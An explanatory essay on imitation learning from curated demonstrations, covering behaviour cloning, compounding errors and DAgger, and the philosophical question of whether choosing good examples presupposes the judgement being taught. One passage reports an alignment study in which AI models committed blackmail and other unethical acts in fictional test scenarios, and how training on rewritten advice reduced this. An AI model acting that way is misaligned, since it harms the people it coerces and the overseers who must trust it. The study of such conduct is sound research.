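# Curated demonstrations in imitation learning, and whether choosing good examples requires the judgement being taught

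## What is imitation learning from chosen demonstrations?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from recorded examples of behaviour. Engineers use it when showing the behaviour they want is easier than specifying it as a rule or a reward (a number that scores an output). A robot arm can learn from recordings of a person steering it, a car from human driving, and a chat assistant from written answers. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls imitation learning the dominant framework for understanding how language models learn, since researchers can treat the text a model trains on as a record of people acting, with each word as an act.

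Each recorded example is a demonstration. For a robot, this is a trajectory, a series of situations paired with the action the demonstrator took in each; for a language model, it is a prompt with its answer. The learner is the system that trains on the demonstrations. It acquires a policy, a rule for choosing an action, or the next word, in a given situation. The selector decides before training which demonstrations the learner will get, and may be a person, a rule, an automatic test or another model. Curation is the broader term for choosing, discarding, rewriting and weighting demonstrations.

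Suppose a team wants an assistant that gives good advice to people in moral dilemmas. The team collects letters from 200 people. One writer has found out that her closest colleague falsifies his expenses to pay for a child's medical treatment, and she asks whether to report him. A pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an adviser, drafts five replies to each letter, 1,000 in all. The team reads the drafts, keeps 100, and trains the model on those.

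### The training rule

The plainest way to train on the 100 replies is behaviour cloning, which turns imitation into an ordinary prediction problem: given the situation, predict what the demonstrator did. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Training adjusts the policy to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s), summed over every demonstrated pair (s, a)

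A demonstrated action to which the policy gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. At probability 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The loss therefore falls as the policy shifts probability onto the demonstrated actions, and because the probabilities in any one situation sum to one, that probability must come from the other actions. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that when data are plentiful, lowering the loss brings the learner's distribution of actions close to the demonstrator's, but only in the situations the demonstrator visited.

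Supervised fine-tuning of a language model looks at first like something else. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, defines it as further training of a pretrained model on a curated set of prompts x and answers y, with the loss − Σ log π(y | x), as if each prompt had a single action, the whole answer. But the model produces its answer one word at a time (strictly one token, a word or a piece of one). The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the prompt and the words before it, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

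log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the behaviour cloning loss again, where the situation s is the prompt plus the words so far and the action a is the next word. A 200-word reply contains 200 demonstrated actions, so the team's 100 replies would supply about 20,000 if each were that length.

Neither formula has a term for whether an action is good. A reply that the team kept by mistake counts as much, per word, as its best one. The 900 discarded drafts are not in the sum, so the learner gets no indication of what was wrong with them. The team's beliefs about good advice can affect the model only through which replies are in the set.

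### Why small errors compound

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the inputs seen in training and in use are drawn independently from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that an imitator breaks this assumption because its actions help determine which situation it faces next. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the problem to work from 1988.

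When a robot makes a slightly wrong movement, it reaches a position that no demonstrator occupied. The camera image is then out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the next movement is likely to be worse. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives this as the standard account of compounding errors. The similar problem in language models is called exposure bias. As *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains it, the model trains on prefixes from a reference text but in use continues from its own earlier words. For example, the assistant might begin its reply to the woman with the falsifying colleague by promising that nobody will ever find out. If none of the 100 kept replies begins with such a promise, none shows how to continue from it or take it back.

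Ross and Bagnell put a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, which the literature calls the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the learner departs from the demonstrator, or "expert", in situations that the expert visits. Then the total costs satisfy

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains simply why the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. If the learner has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses all T − t + 1 steps from that point on. Summing over all t gives an average loss of roughly εT²/2, as long as mistakes are rare. With ε = 0.001, the learner loses about 4.9 steps on average in a task of 100 steps and about 18.8, nearly four times as many,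 in a task of 200.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do reach this quadratic growth, and propose a remedy, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts for itself, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation where the learner ended up. Those pairs join the training set, the learner trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. For a policy whose error rate is ε in its own situations, the bound becomes

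J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with the horizon. For 100 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and u equal to 1, the bound drops from 10 to 0.1, provided that the learner is as accurate in its own situations as it was in the expert's, which is harder. Where one mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T and the square is back. *Toward the Fundamental Limits* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat it, even one that may question the expert as it goes.

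For the advice team, the remedy would mean reading the assistant's own half-finished replies, bad openings included, and writing the best continuation of each.

Later theory is less uniformly pessimistic about language models. Sriraman and colleagues report that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss above needs no more demonstrations for long tasks than for short ones, and that interacting with the expert brings no improvement in the worst case, provided that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, the total reward has a fixed maximum, and the demonstrations are clean. Their own contribution is to drop the last condition by supposing that each demonstrated action has some probability of coming from noise instead of from the expert the learner is meant to match. Once that probability exceeds roughly one over the horizon, the number of recorded demonstrations needed grows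 exponentially with the horizon, but a learner that can query the same noisy expert in its own situations avoids this growth. For a reply of 200 words the threshold is, constants aside, about one stray word per reply, and machine-written drafts may well exceed it even after a careful reading.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces or angles a robot uses, the error can grow exponentially with the horizon even in control problems that look harmless, whereas with discrete tokens the growth is at most polynomial. The paper also shows that plain behaviour cloning avoids the compounding if the expert's data spread widely enough over the possible situations, which is directly relevant to choosing demonstrations.

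Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, also provide experimental evidence from language models that act over many turns. They used DAgger to train two small models to repair software, with a larger model as teacher. At each turn a random draw decided whether the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher's share of turns shrank as training went on. Whichever acted, the teacher supplied the answer that the student was trained to match. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the students solved 27.3% and 29.8%, which was 3.9 and 3.6 points above the strongest rival method, which also trains on the student's own situations. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's own trajectories ranked lower, even though the researchers had used software tests to discard the teacher's failures. This comparison is informative because DAgger and supervised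 fine-tuning here share a teacher and a type of loss and differ mainly in the situations they cover. The size of the advantage is less certain, since on a further 100 held-back tasks the lead over the strongest rival was one task for the smaller student and three for the larger.

So the choice of situations matters as well as the choice of actions. Coverage is the extent to which the demonstrations represent the range of situations met in use, and faultless replies can still produce a poor adviser if their coverage is thin. Selecting for quality can reduce coverage. The team's 100 replies can answer at most 100 of the 200 letters, so at least half of the dilemmas are left out of the training set, and if the model drafts its best prose about easy cases, the hard ones will be dropped first. The team also cannot determine a reply's value from reading it alone. Belkhale and colleagues define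 a dataset's quality by how closely the situations the trained policy reaches match those the expert reaches, so quality depends on the learner and its training method.

### Where judgement enters

Li and colleagues classify training methods by where the situations come from, where the actions come from, and how much weight each pair gets. A team that curates by hand has more openings than that, because it can also throw demonstrations out or change them:

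1. Who demonstrates. The team let a pretrained model write the drafts. It could have asked counsellors, clergy or the letter-writers' friends, and would have had a different thousand to choose from.
2. Which situations the set contains. Someone decided that these 200 letters are what moral dilemmas look like, and left out, perhaps, everything about war or religion.
3. Which outputs to keep. This is selection in the narrow sense, the 100 out of 1,000.
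4. How to rewrite them. An editor who strikes out a glib opening, or adds the reason behind a recommendation, has made a demonstration that nobody originally gave.
5. How to weight them. Discarding a reply is giving it a weight of zero, but there are subtler ways.

Even a routine detail, such as how the loss is added up, can determine how much each example counts. Under Chopra's formula, a 400-word reply contributes four times as many terms as a 100-word reply. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) divides the loss on each answer by its length, so that long and short answers count equally. It notes that within an answer, a filler word still counts as much as a word that is part of the action. In a letter of advice, each word of "I am sorry to hear this" counts as much as each word of "you should tell her".

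Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a dataset similar to the team's. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The researchers divided the company's constitution, its written statement of how Claude should behave and why, into sections and generated scenarios from them. Claude drafted and revised the user's message, answered it with an added instruction to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 for the drafting because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. The process requires judgement to choose the demonstrator, create the scenarios and rewrite the answers, and it relies throughout on the judgement already written into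 the constitution.

These points of entry did not matter equally. The researchers measured how often the trained model did something unethical, such as blackmail, in fictional test scenarios. When they left out the revision of the users' messages, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline. When they left out the rewriting of the answers, it was 19%, which they report as a nineteenfold difference. A separate experiment tested filtering alone, using transcripts in which the model itself faced the temptation. Another model removed every case of misconduct, and training on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. These are a company's figures for its own models on three kinds of scenario, and the two datasets differ in more than the method of curation. Still, training only on transcripts of acceptable conduct was not enough to remove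 most of the misconduct.

Does picking the hundred replies require the judgement about moral dilemmas that the replies are meant to teach, as philosophers have long objected? How sound can the model's advice be on dilemmas that the replies don't cover and the people who chose them didn't foresee?

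## Why might choosing good examples presuppose the judgement being taught?

The circularity objection is that nobody can choose good examples without already having the judgement the examples are meant to teach. Philosophers arrived at it while asking how people learn what is right, and an early version is based on a case that could have been a letter to the advice team.

In Plato's *Euthyphro* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Euthyphro is prosecuting his father for murder. A hired workman had killed one of the family's slaves in a drunken rage, so the father tied him up, threw him into a ditch and sent a messenger to Athens to ask a religious adviser what to do. The workman died of hunger and cold before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's relatives think it unholy for a son to prosecute his father, but Euthyphro is certain they are wrong. Socrates says that only someone very wise could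 rightly bring such a charge, and asks him what holiness is.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what holiness is, and Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer, whoever the wrongdoer may be. Socrates replies that many other acts are holy too, and that he had asked for "the essential aspect, by which all holy acts are holy", not for one or two examples. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, he wants "a standard to which I may look" so that he can judge whether any act is holy. Someone who asked the advice team what good advice is, and received a folder of the hundred chosen replies, could make the same complaint.

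Socrates then explains why the lack of a standard matters more in some subjects than in others. People can settle a disagreement about number by doing the arithmetic, and one about size or weight by measuring or weighing. Disagreements about right and wrong make people enemies because there is no such procedure to settle them. The same distinction applies to curation. Li and colleagues could weed out failed software repairs by running tests, although somebody had to write those tests, but there is no such test for a reply to the woman whose colleague falsifies his expenses.

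Agreement among the judges would not give Socrates what he wants either. He asks what he would learn about the nature of holiness if Euthyphro could prove that every god thinks the workman's death wrongful. Even a unanimous verdict covers only one case, so the team would be no closer to a standard if ten readers voted on each reply and always agreed.

Plato also has Socrates ask whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first. We can similarly ask whether the team kept a reply because it was good, or whether the reply is good because the team kept it. If keeping a reply makes it good, the circularity objection fails, since it applies only to selectors who can be wrong. But then the team could never keep a reply by mistake.

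Socrates asks for a standard and says how he would use it, but he does not argue in this exchange that people need one to recognise a holy act. They may not need one, just as a person may be able to tell a tall man from a short one without a ruler.

### Recognising the thing one is looking for

Plato's *Meno*, in W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation, comes closer to filling that gap. Socrates has admitted that he has no idea what virtue is, and proposes that he and Meno look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates will look for something without knowing at all what it is. Even if Socrates happened upon it, Meno asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates calls the argument captious and restates it as a dilemma: a man cannot inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about.

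Meno's own wording fits the team's position better than the dilemma does. The team already has a thousand drafts, and its difficulty is recognising the good ones, if there are any. A reader who knew nothing about good advice could put even the best reply to the woman with the dishonest colleague on the wrong pile. The half of the dilemma about people who already know has little force here, because the team is choosing replies to train a model. It may know very well what good advice is and still need a hundred replies for that purpose.

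Meno also assumes that the inquirer is completely ignorant, and it is far from clear that this is true of anyone who sorts advice. Plato answered that the inquirer does not start from nothing, because learning is the recollection of what the soul once knew.

### Judging the model before following it

People often learn by following someone they admire, but they may still need a standard to judge whether that person is a good example. Euthyphro also appeals to an example. He says that everyone believes Zeus is the best and most just of the gods, and that Zeus chained his own father for devouring his children. Socrates replies that he finds such stories about the gods hard to accept, so he is judging Zeus as an example before learning from him.

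More than two thousand years later, Kant made the same point about moral examples in general in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He writes that one could hardly do morality a worse service than to try to derive it from examples. Anyone who offers an example must already have judged by moral principles whether it is fit to serve as a model, so the concept of morality cannot come from the example. Even "the holy one of the Gospel" must be compared with our ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy. Kant adds that the ideal does not come from God either, because reason forms our concept of God as the highest good from its own idea of moral perfection.

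Kant concludes that "in morality there is no imitation" and that examples serve only for encouragement. He means that an example proves people can do what the law commands, and shows them in a particular case what the rule expresses in general. In a footnote, he observes that even young children feel the force of an upright action done under great temptation. But he holds that the example gets its authority from the law. In the translation of the *Groundwork* reprinted in LibreTexts' *Immanuel Kant*, he writes that respect for a person is properly only respect for the law of which that person gives us an example.

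A selector could use one of Kant's tests to appraise drafts by principle. Suppose a draft advises the woman to promise her colleague silence, get a confession out of him and then report him. Kant asks whether the person making such a promise could will that everyone in difficulty should make promises they do not mean to keep. If everyone did, nobody would believe a promise, so nobody could make one. A selector who accepts this reasoning discards the draft, however well it reads and however many admired people have done the same.

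Kant gives a further reason why the standard for judging the drafts cannot come from the drafts themselves. He says that reason requires complete honesty in friendship even if there has never been an honest friend. Similarly, none of the five drafts written for the woman may be any good. A team that only compared them with one another would keep the least bad one. To see that it should keep none, the team has to compare them with something other than the drafts.

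According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant insists on finding moral principles without drawing on observation, partly because moral requirements appear to us as unconditionally necessary and observation can only show what people in fact do. A reader who believes instead that our principles come from upbringing and experience can still accept the argument's claim that a person must apply them to an example before taking it as a model. But she cannot agree that examples had no part in forming them, and much of the later dispute is over this point.

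Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* gives admired people a much larger role, but it faces a version of the same difficulty. Aristotle defines virtue of character as a settled disposition to choose the mean between too much and too little, as a person of practical wisdom would determine it by reasoning. Courage, for example, involves as much fear as such a person would judge right. Aristotle later adds that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good. Critics have called this circular, because we must consult the wise to learn which dispositions are virtues, but must already be able to tell who is virtuous to know who is wise. Aristotle names the statesman Pericles as an example of a wise person, but someone who doubted that Pericles was wise would need a way to settle the doubt.

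Aristotle's definition of virtue may survive this circularity, since two things can depend on each other and both be real. The circularity is a bigger problem when the definition is used to find good examples. Suppose the team decides it is not fit to judge the replies and hires wise counsellors to do it. It now has to choose the counsellors, and a team that could not tell good advice from bad will have difficulty telling a wise counsellor from a confident one. Exemplarists, who base ethics on the people we admire, deny that we need a prior concept of virtue to identify those people.

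### Which comes first, the standard or the cases?

So far the standard has come first and the cases second. But people also test standards against cases, and this makes the problem worse.

In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) borrows an example from Descartes in which someone wants to remove the bad apples from a heap before they infect the rest. This is easy because good and bad apples look, feel and taste different. If the heap consists of beliefs instead, she first has to find a good method for telling good beliefs from bad. The natural way to check a method is to see whether it leaves her with good beliefs, but she can do this only if she can already tell which beliefs are good. Chisholm imagines a sceptic asking why, if she can already tell, she thinks she needs a general method.

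Chisholm expresses the difficulty as two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide whether we know? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reports a moral version by the philosopher Michael DePaul, who asks which of our actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. For the advice team, the questions would be which of the thousand replies are good and what makes a reply good. If the team has to answer each question before the other, it cannot answer either.

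The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to the second book of *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*. The first book describes five patterns of argument that lead a person to suspend judgement, three of which are relevant to the problem. Sextus writes that a proof may need a further proof, and so on without end, or the arguer may stop by assuming something, or the proof may itself need support from what it was meant to establish.

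Suppose the team writes a guideline to keep replies that respect the letter-writer's own decision, then finds that it lets through a cheerful reply to a father who has resolved to gamble his daughter's savings. One member concludes that the guideline is wrong, another that the reply is acceptable. If they appeal to a deeper principle, someone can ask what supports it. If they assume the guideline is right, then, as Sextus points out, a rival who assumes the opposite is just as credible. And if they defend the guideline by pointing to the good replies it keeps, and call those replies good because they follow the guideline, their argument is circular.

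Sextus distinguishes a criterion for deciding what is real from a criterion for conducting one's life. He says sceptics can act without the first by following nature, bodily need, law and custom, and the skills they have learned, while not claiming that any of these is correct. A team of such sceptics could still choose demonstrations by keeping the replies its own society approves of, without saying that those replies are good.

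On the circularity objection, a selector with good judgement can choose good examples but did not get that judgement from them. The problem of the criterion raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone could have acquired that judgement at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this sceptical conclusion needs two assumptions: that neither of the problem's two questions can be answered independently of the other, and that neither can be answered at all unless one can be answered independently. Chisholm rejects the first assumption and starts from particular cases, a position he calls particularism.

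### The objection in premises

None of these texts is about training data, and they do not all make the same claim. Put together and applied to the advice replies, they yield the following premises:

1. Training on the selected replies will teach good advice only if the selected replies are for the most part good.
2. The team can pick out good replies, other than by luck, only by judging them against some standard of good advice.
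3. Nobody can judge by a standard without being able to state it and justify it in full.
4. Judging the replies correctly takes the same competence that the model is meant to gain.
5. Whatever makes the selected replies good was already contained in the standard before the team applied it.

Every version of the objection uses premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 reflects the training rule, which raises the probability of whatever replies the team keeps, good or bad. Premise 2 is Kant's point about examples. The remaining premises lead to three different conclusions, and people who argue about the objection can easily misunderstand each other if they have different conclusions in mind.

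With premise 3, the conclusion is that nobody can select good examples without a full theory of goodness, which is the theory reading. Socrates's demand for the one aspect that all holy acts share gives it some support, but the rest of the evidence is against it, including some from Kant. He thinks that ordinary people have as good a hope of judging an action rightly as any philosopher, and perhaps a better one, because philosophers confuse themselves with irrelevant considerations. He says that moral concepts have their seat in the most common human reason as much as in the most speculative. On his view, appraising an example requires a principle that the judge uses but need not be able to write down. The problem of the criterion does not require a theory either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could know which propositions are true, and how to tell, without having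 any theory of what truth is. If premise 3 were correct, no parent could have chosen a good example for a child without such a theory of goodness, which is hard to believe.

Premise 5 gives the containment reading, on which the examples add nothing that the selector's standard did not already contain. Taken literally, this is false of the hundred replies. Specifying which 100 of the 1,000 drafts were chosen takes only about 464 bits, as much as 58 characters of ordinary computer text, while the replies run to some 20,000 words. Nearly everything in them came from the model that wrote the drafts, and the team only chose which drafts to include.

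A defender will answer that the drafts supplied words and facts, whereas the standard supplied everything that made some of them good. Suppose one draft suggests that the woman first ask her colleague whether he knows about the firm's hardship fund. Nobody on the team had thought of this, but everyone sees at once that the draft is better than the other four. Perhaps their standard already contained this verdict in the sense that the axioms of geometry contain every theorem. But people learn a good deal from theorems, so in this sense premise 5 does not show that examples teach nothing. If "contain" means that somebody had already drawn the conclusion, the premise is false here. That leaves the containment reading with the narrower claim that seeing examples never changes the standard itself, which needs its own argument. Kant has one, since he thinks the standard comes from pure reason,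 but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that people learn their standards from experience.

The competence reading, the strongest of the three, rests on premise 4. It requires only that telling good advice from bad takes good judgement about the dilemmas themselves. The team need not have a theory, and the drafts may contain things the team had not thought of. To see that a reply to the woman is glib, a reader has to notice what it leaves out: the sick child, the employer's loss, what the colleague might say if she spoke to him first, and what will happen to her if someone else finds out that she knew. The reader also needs some idea of how much each of these matters. The team hopes the model will learn to notice and weigh such things. Having a principle does not remove the need for judgement. Kant says that moral laws require "a power of judgment sharpened through experience" to distinguish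 the cases in which they apply, and his rule against false promises, which rules out one draft, does not settle whether the woman should report her colleague.

Even so, whether premise 4 is true depends on how strictly one reads the word "same". The team compares five finished replies, while the model will have to write its own, and recognising a good answer may take less judgement than producing one. The team also has to be right only about these 200 letters, but the model will receive letters that nobody on the team has read, about situations none of them has had to judge.

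## Can good examples be recognised without a theory of goodness?

The philosopher Peter Geach thought Socrates was wrong to reject Euthyphro's example and ask for a definition. In his 1966 commentary on the *Euthyphro*, he attributes to Socrates the assumption that anyone who knows they are using a word correctly can state a general criterion for using it. If that were so, people without a definition could not know whether their examples were examples of the right thing, and the examples would be useless to them. Geach calls this the Socratic fallacy. He replies that people know many things without being able to define the words they use to express them, and that a set of examples sometimes explains a word better than a definition does.

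This undermines the theory reading of the circularity objection, on which nobody can choose good examples without a full theory of goodness. A member of the advice team can know that blackmailing the dishonest colleague would be bad advice without being able to define good advice. Scholars disagree about whether Socrates really assumed that recognising examples requires a definition, and he had another reason to ask for a standard, since Euthyphro's own relatives thought the prosecution was unholy. People can do without a definition when they agree about an example, but pointing to the example again will not help if they disagree about it.

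Chisholm generalises Geach's point in his answer to the problem of the criterion, which he calls particularism. A particularist starts with particular things we know, such as that we have hands, and works out criteria of knowledge from them. Chisholm calls the opposite procedure methodism, which means starting with a criterion, such as that all knowledge comes from the senses, and rejecting whatever fails it. He objects that such a criterion is arbitrary until some case supports it. He admits that particularists beg the question against the sceptic, who will ask how they know their cases, but he thinks nobody can deal with the problem without doing so.

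Begging the question is a minor problem when the claim is that we have hands, but a more serious one with moral dilemmas. Two teams might each begin with twenty replies they are sure of, have none in common, and derive incompatible guidelines. Particularism allows both starting points and gives an outsider no reason to prefer either.

In the *Meno*, Plato gives his own account of where such starting points come from. Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how long the sides of a square must be to give it twice the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy says four feet, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then three, which gives nine. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy sees by counting triangles that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. Socrates concludes that the boy had true opinions in him all along,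 and that his soul acquired them before birth.

Socrates does not vouch for every detail of this story, and he asks leading questions. Still, the boy recognised a solution he could not have produced, much like the reader who saw at once that asking about the firm's hardship fund was better than anything she had thought of. Unlike the reader, though, the boy could check the solution by counting triangles. Recollection also still requires a standard, which on this account the judge has from the start. Plato's answer therefore supports the competence reading, on which the selector needs good judgement but no theory.

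Later in the *Meno*, Socrates says that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as a man who knows the way. But he adds that people don't hold on to true opinions for long unless they work out why they are true. A reader who approves of a reply and rejects a nearly identical one a few days later has opinions of this unstable kind.

### Revising cases and principles together

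Nelson Goodman described one way to justify opinions in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In logic, he wrote, we justify a rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and an inference by showing that it fits the rules. When the two conflict, we amend the rule if we cannot accept the inference, and reject the inference if we are unwilling to amend the rule. Goodman grants that this is circular and calls the circle virtuous. John Rawls applied the procedure to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end state reflective equilibrium.

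The advice team can use its guidelines and its verdicts on particular replies to correct each other. Its guideline about respecting the letter-writer's own decision permitted the reply to the father who meant to gamble his daughter's savings. The team is surer that this reply is bad than that the guideline is right, so it adds an exception for decisions that would seriously harm someone who has no say in them. The amended guideline rules out a reply the team had already kept, which encouraged a mother to move abroad without consulting her teenage son. On rereading that reply, the team sees that it had forgotten the son and drops the reply.

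If people reason this way, they need not answer either of Chisholm's questions before the other. Such reasoning also counts against the remaining claim of the containment reading, that seeing examples never changes the standard. The team would not have written its exception for third parties without reading the gambler's letter.

Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that beliefs with no credibility of their own do not gain any by fitting together, just as a novel does not become true by being consistent. Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) had already offered a safeguard. It counts only the judgements of people who are reasonably intelligent and well informed, willing to reconsider, and able to imagine other people's interests. They must judge calmly, with nothing to gain, and without consciously applying an ethical principle. Anyone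 can check for these conditions without knowing which judgements are correct, so the safeguard is not circular. It would exclude a reader who was drunk or had taken a bribe, but not one who shares a blind spot with everybody she grew up with.

### Pointing to good people

Kant held that we must judge a person by moral principles before taking that person as a model. In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) reverses this order. She holds that we identify exemplars, people of outstanding moral goodness, through the emotion of admiration, and define our other moral terms by pointing to them.

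She takes the method from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who asked how people could talk about water for thousands of years without knowing what it was. They answered that a speaker can point to a sample, such as the liquid in a lake, and use "water" to refer to whatever is the same liquid. The speaker doesn't need a description of the liquid's nature, and may even believe a false one. Not everyone has to be good at recognising water, provided that some people are and the others rely on them. Because the word already referred to that liquid, chemists could examine it and discover that it was H₂O. They could also find that a few of the samples were something else.

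In the same way, good people are people like that, where "that" refers to someone such as Confucius or St Francis. A virtue is a trait we admire in such a person. A right act in given circumstances is the one such a person would think the balance of reasons favours. We can pick these people out without knowing what makes them good, and learn that later from biographies, stories and psychological research, just as chemists later discovered what water is made of.

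If this works, Kant's argument fails at the first step, because admiration picks out the model without a prior concept of goodness. But the comparison with water has a weak point, because samples of water are alike in sharing a molecular structure, and exemplars may have no deep structure in common. Zagzebski allows this in a later article, *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), and says "good person" would then be more like "tasty drink" than like "water". She also grants that observation cannot settle which properties count as deep. Someone who studies St Francis will record both his kindness and his clothes, and has to decide that the kindness matters. Her answer is that we assume in advance that people's psychology makes them good. That rules out the clothes, but it doesn't settle which parts of his psychology matter, since those also include his moods and his taste in songs.

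Zagzebski's theory gives the advice team less help than it may seem to, because it concerns admirable people, and the team's hundred replies are acts that don't come from any such person. She doubts that pointing to a few exemplary acts could support a comprehensive moral theory. She advises learners to acquire an exemplar's character before copying particular acts, since the same act may have less moral value when a foolish person does it.

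In 2010, Zagzebski said that a whole community could admire the wrong people, and that even its concept of the good might then be mistaken. She wrote that we are usually right about exemplars only if we can generally trust our disposition to admire. By 2013 she thought that we could not be wrong about most exemplars, just as we could not be wrong about most of what we call water. On this view, if one group regularly calls brutal and greedy people good and another points to the compassionate, the two groups mean different things by "good". This protects each group from error by making their dispute partly about the meaning of a word. Similarly, if a reply is good because the team kept it, the team cannot keep a bad one by mistake. Zagzebski's earlier position is easier to believe, but it makes recognising good examples depend on whether admiration is reliable.

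Kotsonis (2020), in *On the Limitations of Moral Exemplarism*, argues that admiration is not a reliable guide to good examples, because people learn from their society whom to admire. Owning slaves was normal in classical Athens and did not stop a man from being admired, so an Athenian who took his idea of right action from the men he admired would have seen nothing wrong with slavery. Kotsonis makes a similar case about gender. In Homer, Odysseus is the model of courage and cleverness for men, while Penelope is the model of patience and loyalty for women, so men and women learn different virtues from their exemplars. As a modern example, he gives a count of Hollywood films in which women appeared as police action heroes in 24, while 267 starred only men.

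Zagzebski had already replied to much of this in her 2017 book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*. As Kotsonis reports, she accepts that political and religious authorities can control the stories people hear, but says that listeners can criticise them, partly because a story often contains more than its teller can distort. She hypothesises that a conscientious admirer of Hitler in Nazi Germany would have compared Hitler with other people he admired and consulted the feelings of others he trusted, and might have found that something was wrong. Kotsonis answers that only a small minority of Germans saw through the propaganda. He assumes that these were the most virtuous Germans, and so least needed exemplars to teach them.

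The history shows that admiration often goes wrong, which Zagzebski does not deny. But we do not know how many of Hitler's admirers attempted the kind of reflection she describes, so we cannot conclude from the history that admiration went wrong even after such reflection. She compares admiration with sight and memory, which we also trust without a guarantee. But a person who doubts her eyes can touch the object or use a ruler. A person who doubts her admiration can check it mainly against her other feelings and those of her friends, and the same upbringing may have shaped them all.

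Karsten Stueber, a philosopher who prefers Adam Smith's account of morality, notes in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective* (2023) that people tend to trust their own group and conform to its feelings, so a Nazi could have been unmoved by the fact that most of the world thought Hitler a monster. He also doubts that admiration comes first in moral life. Three-year-olds already recognise that hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, but children only later grasp the idea of doing more than duty requires, on which moral admiration depends. Stueber thinks moral concepts grow out of the ordinary practice of holding one another to account, in which we imagine ourselves in the other person's position, and that we must know what is intolerable before we can notice extraordinary goodness.

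The research on children concerns the order in which people acquire concepts. Stueber accepts that Zagzebski could reply that admiration still justifies those concepts, whichever came first, so he adds an argument about justification. As a boy in Germany in the 1970s, he admired the footballer Gerd Müller and had good reason to imitate him in play, but no obligation to become a footballer. Moral reasons are not optional in that way. If we say that moral exemplars bind us because their excellence is moral, we are using the concept that admiration was meant to supply. Zagzebski responds that we emulate exemplars by taking up their point of view and their reasons. Stueber replies that he could imagine Müller's reasons without making them his own.

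### What reflection adds to admiration

Zagzebski says we should trust admiration only when it survives reflection, but her critics suspect that this reflection relies on a prior standard of goodness. Birondo (2017), in a review of her book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, discusses one of her exemplars, Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector who hid people from the Nazis for months at the risk of his life. At first he did it for money, and he seems to have hoped that it would redeem his past sins. Zagzebski thinks we will still admire his courage after reflecting on these motives. Birondo notes that moral concern will temper some people's admiration, and asks how her theory would settle disagreements between cultures about who is admirable without becoming "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll".

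Her definition of reflection, which Birondo quotes with approval, does not mention a moral standard. An emotion passes if it survives over time alongside all our other mental states while we do our best to make them fit their objects. Karger (2024), in *Moral Exemplarism in the Key of Christ*, objects that this seems to beg the question, because a person's own reflection is too subjective to separate true exemplars from false. He proposes measuring all exemplars against a perfect one, Christ. Kant's argument already applies to that proposal, since he counted Christ among the examples we have to judge before we follow them.

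Someone who learns that Socha took money may admire him less. A critic will say that this person has applied a principle about motives. Zagzebski can say that the person's admiration simply faded, and that this is how we discover that motives matter. An observer would find it hard to tell which had happened.

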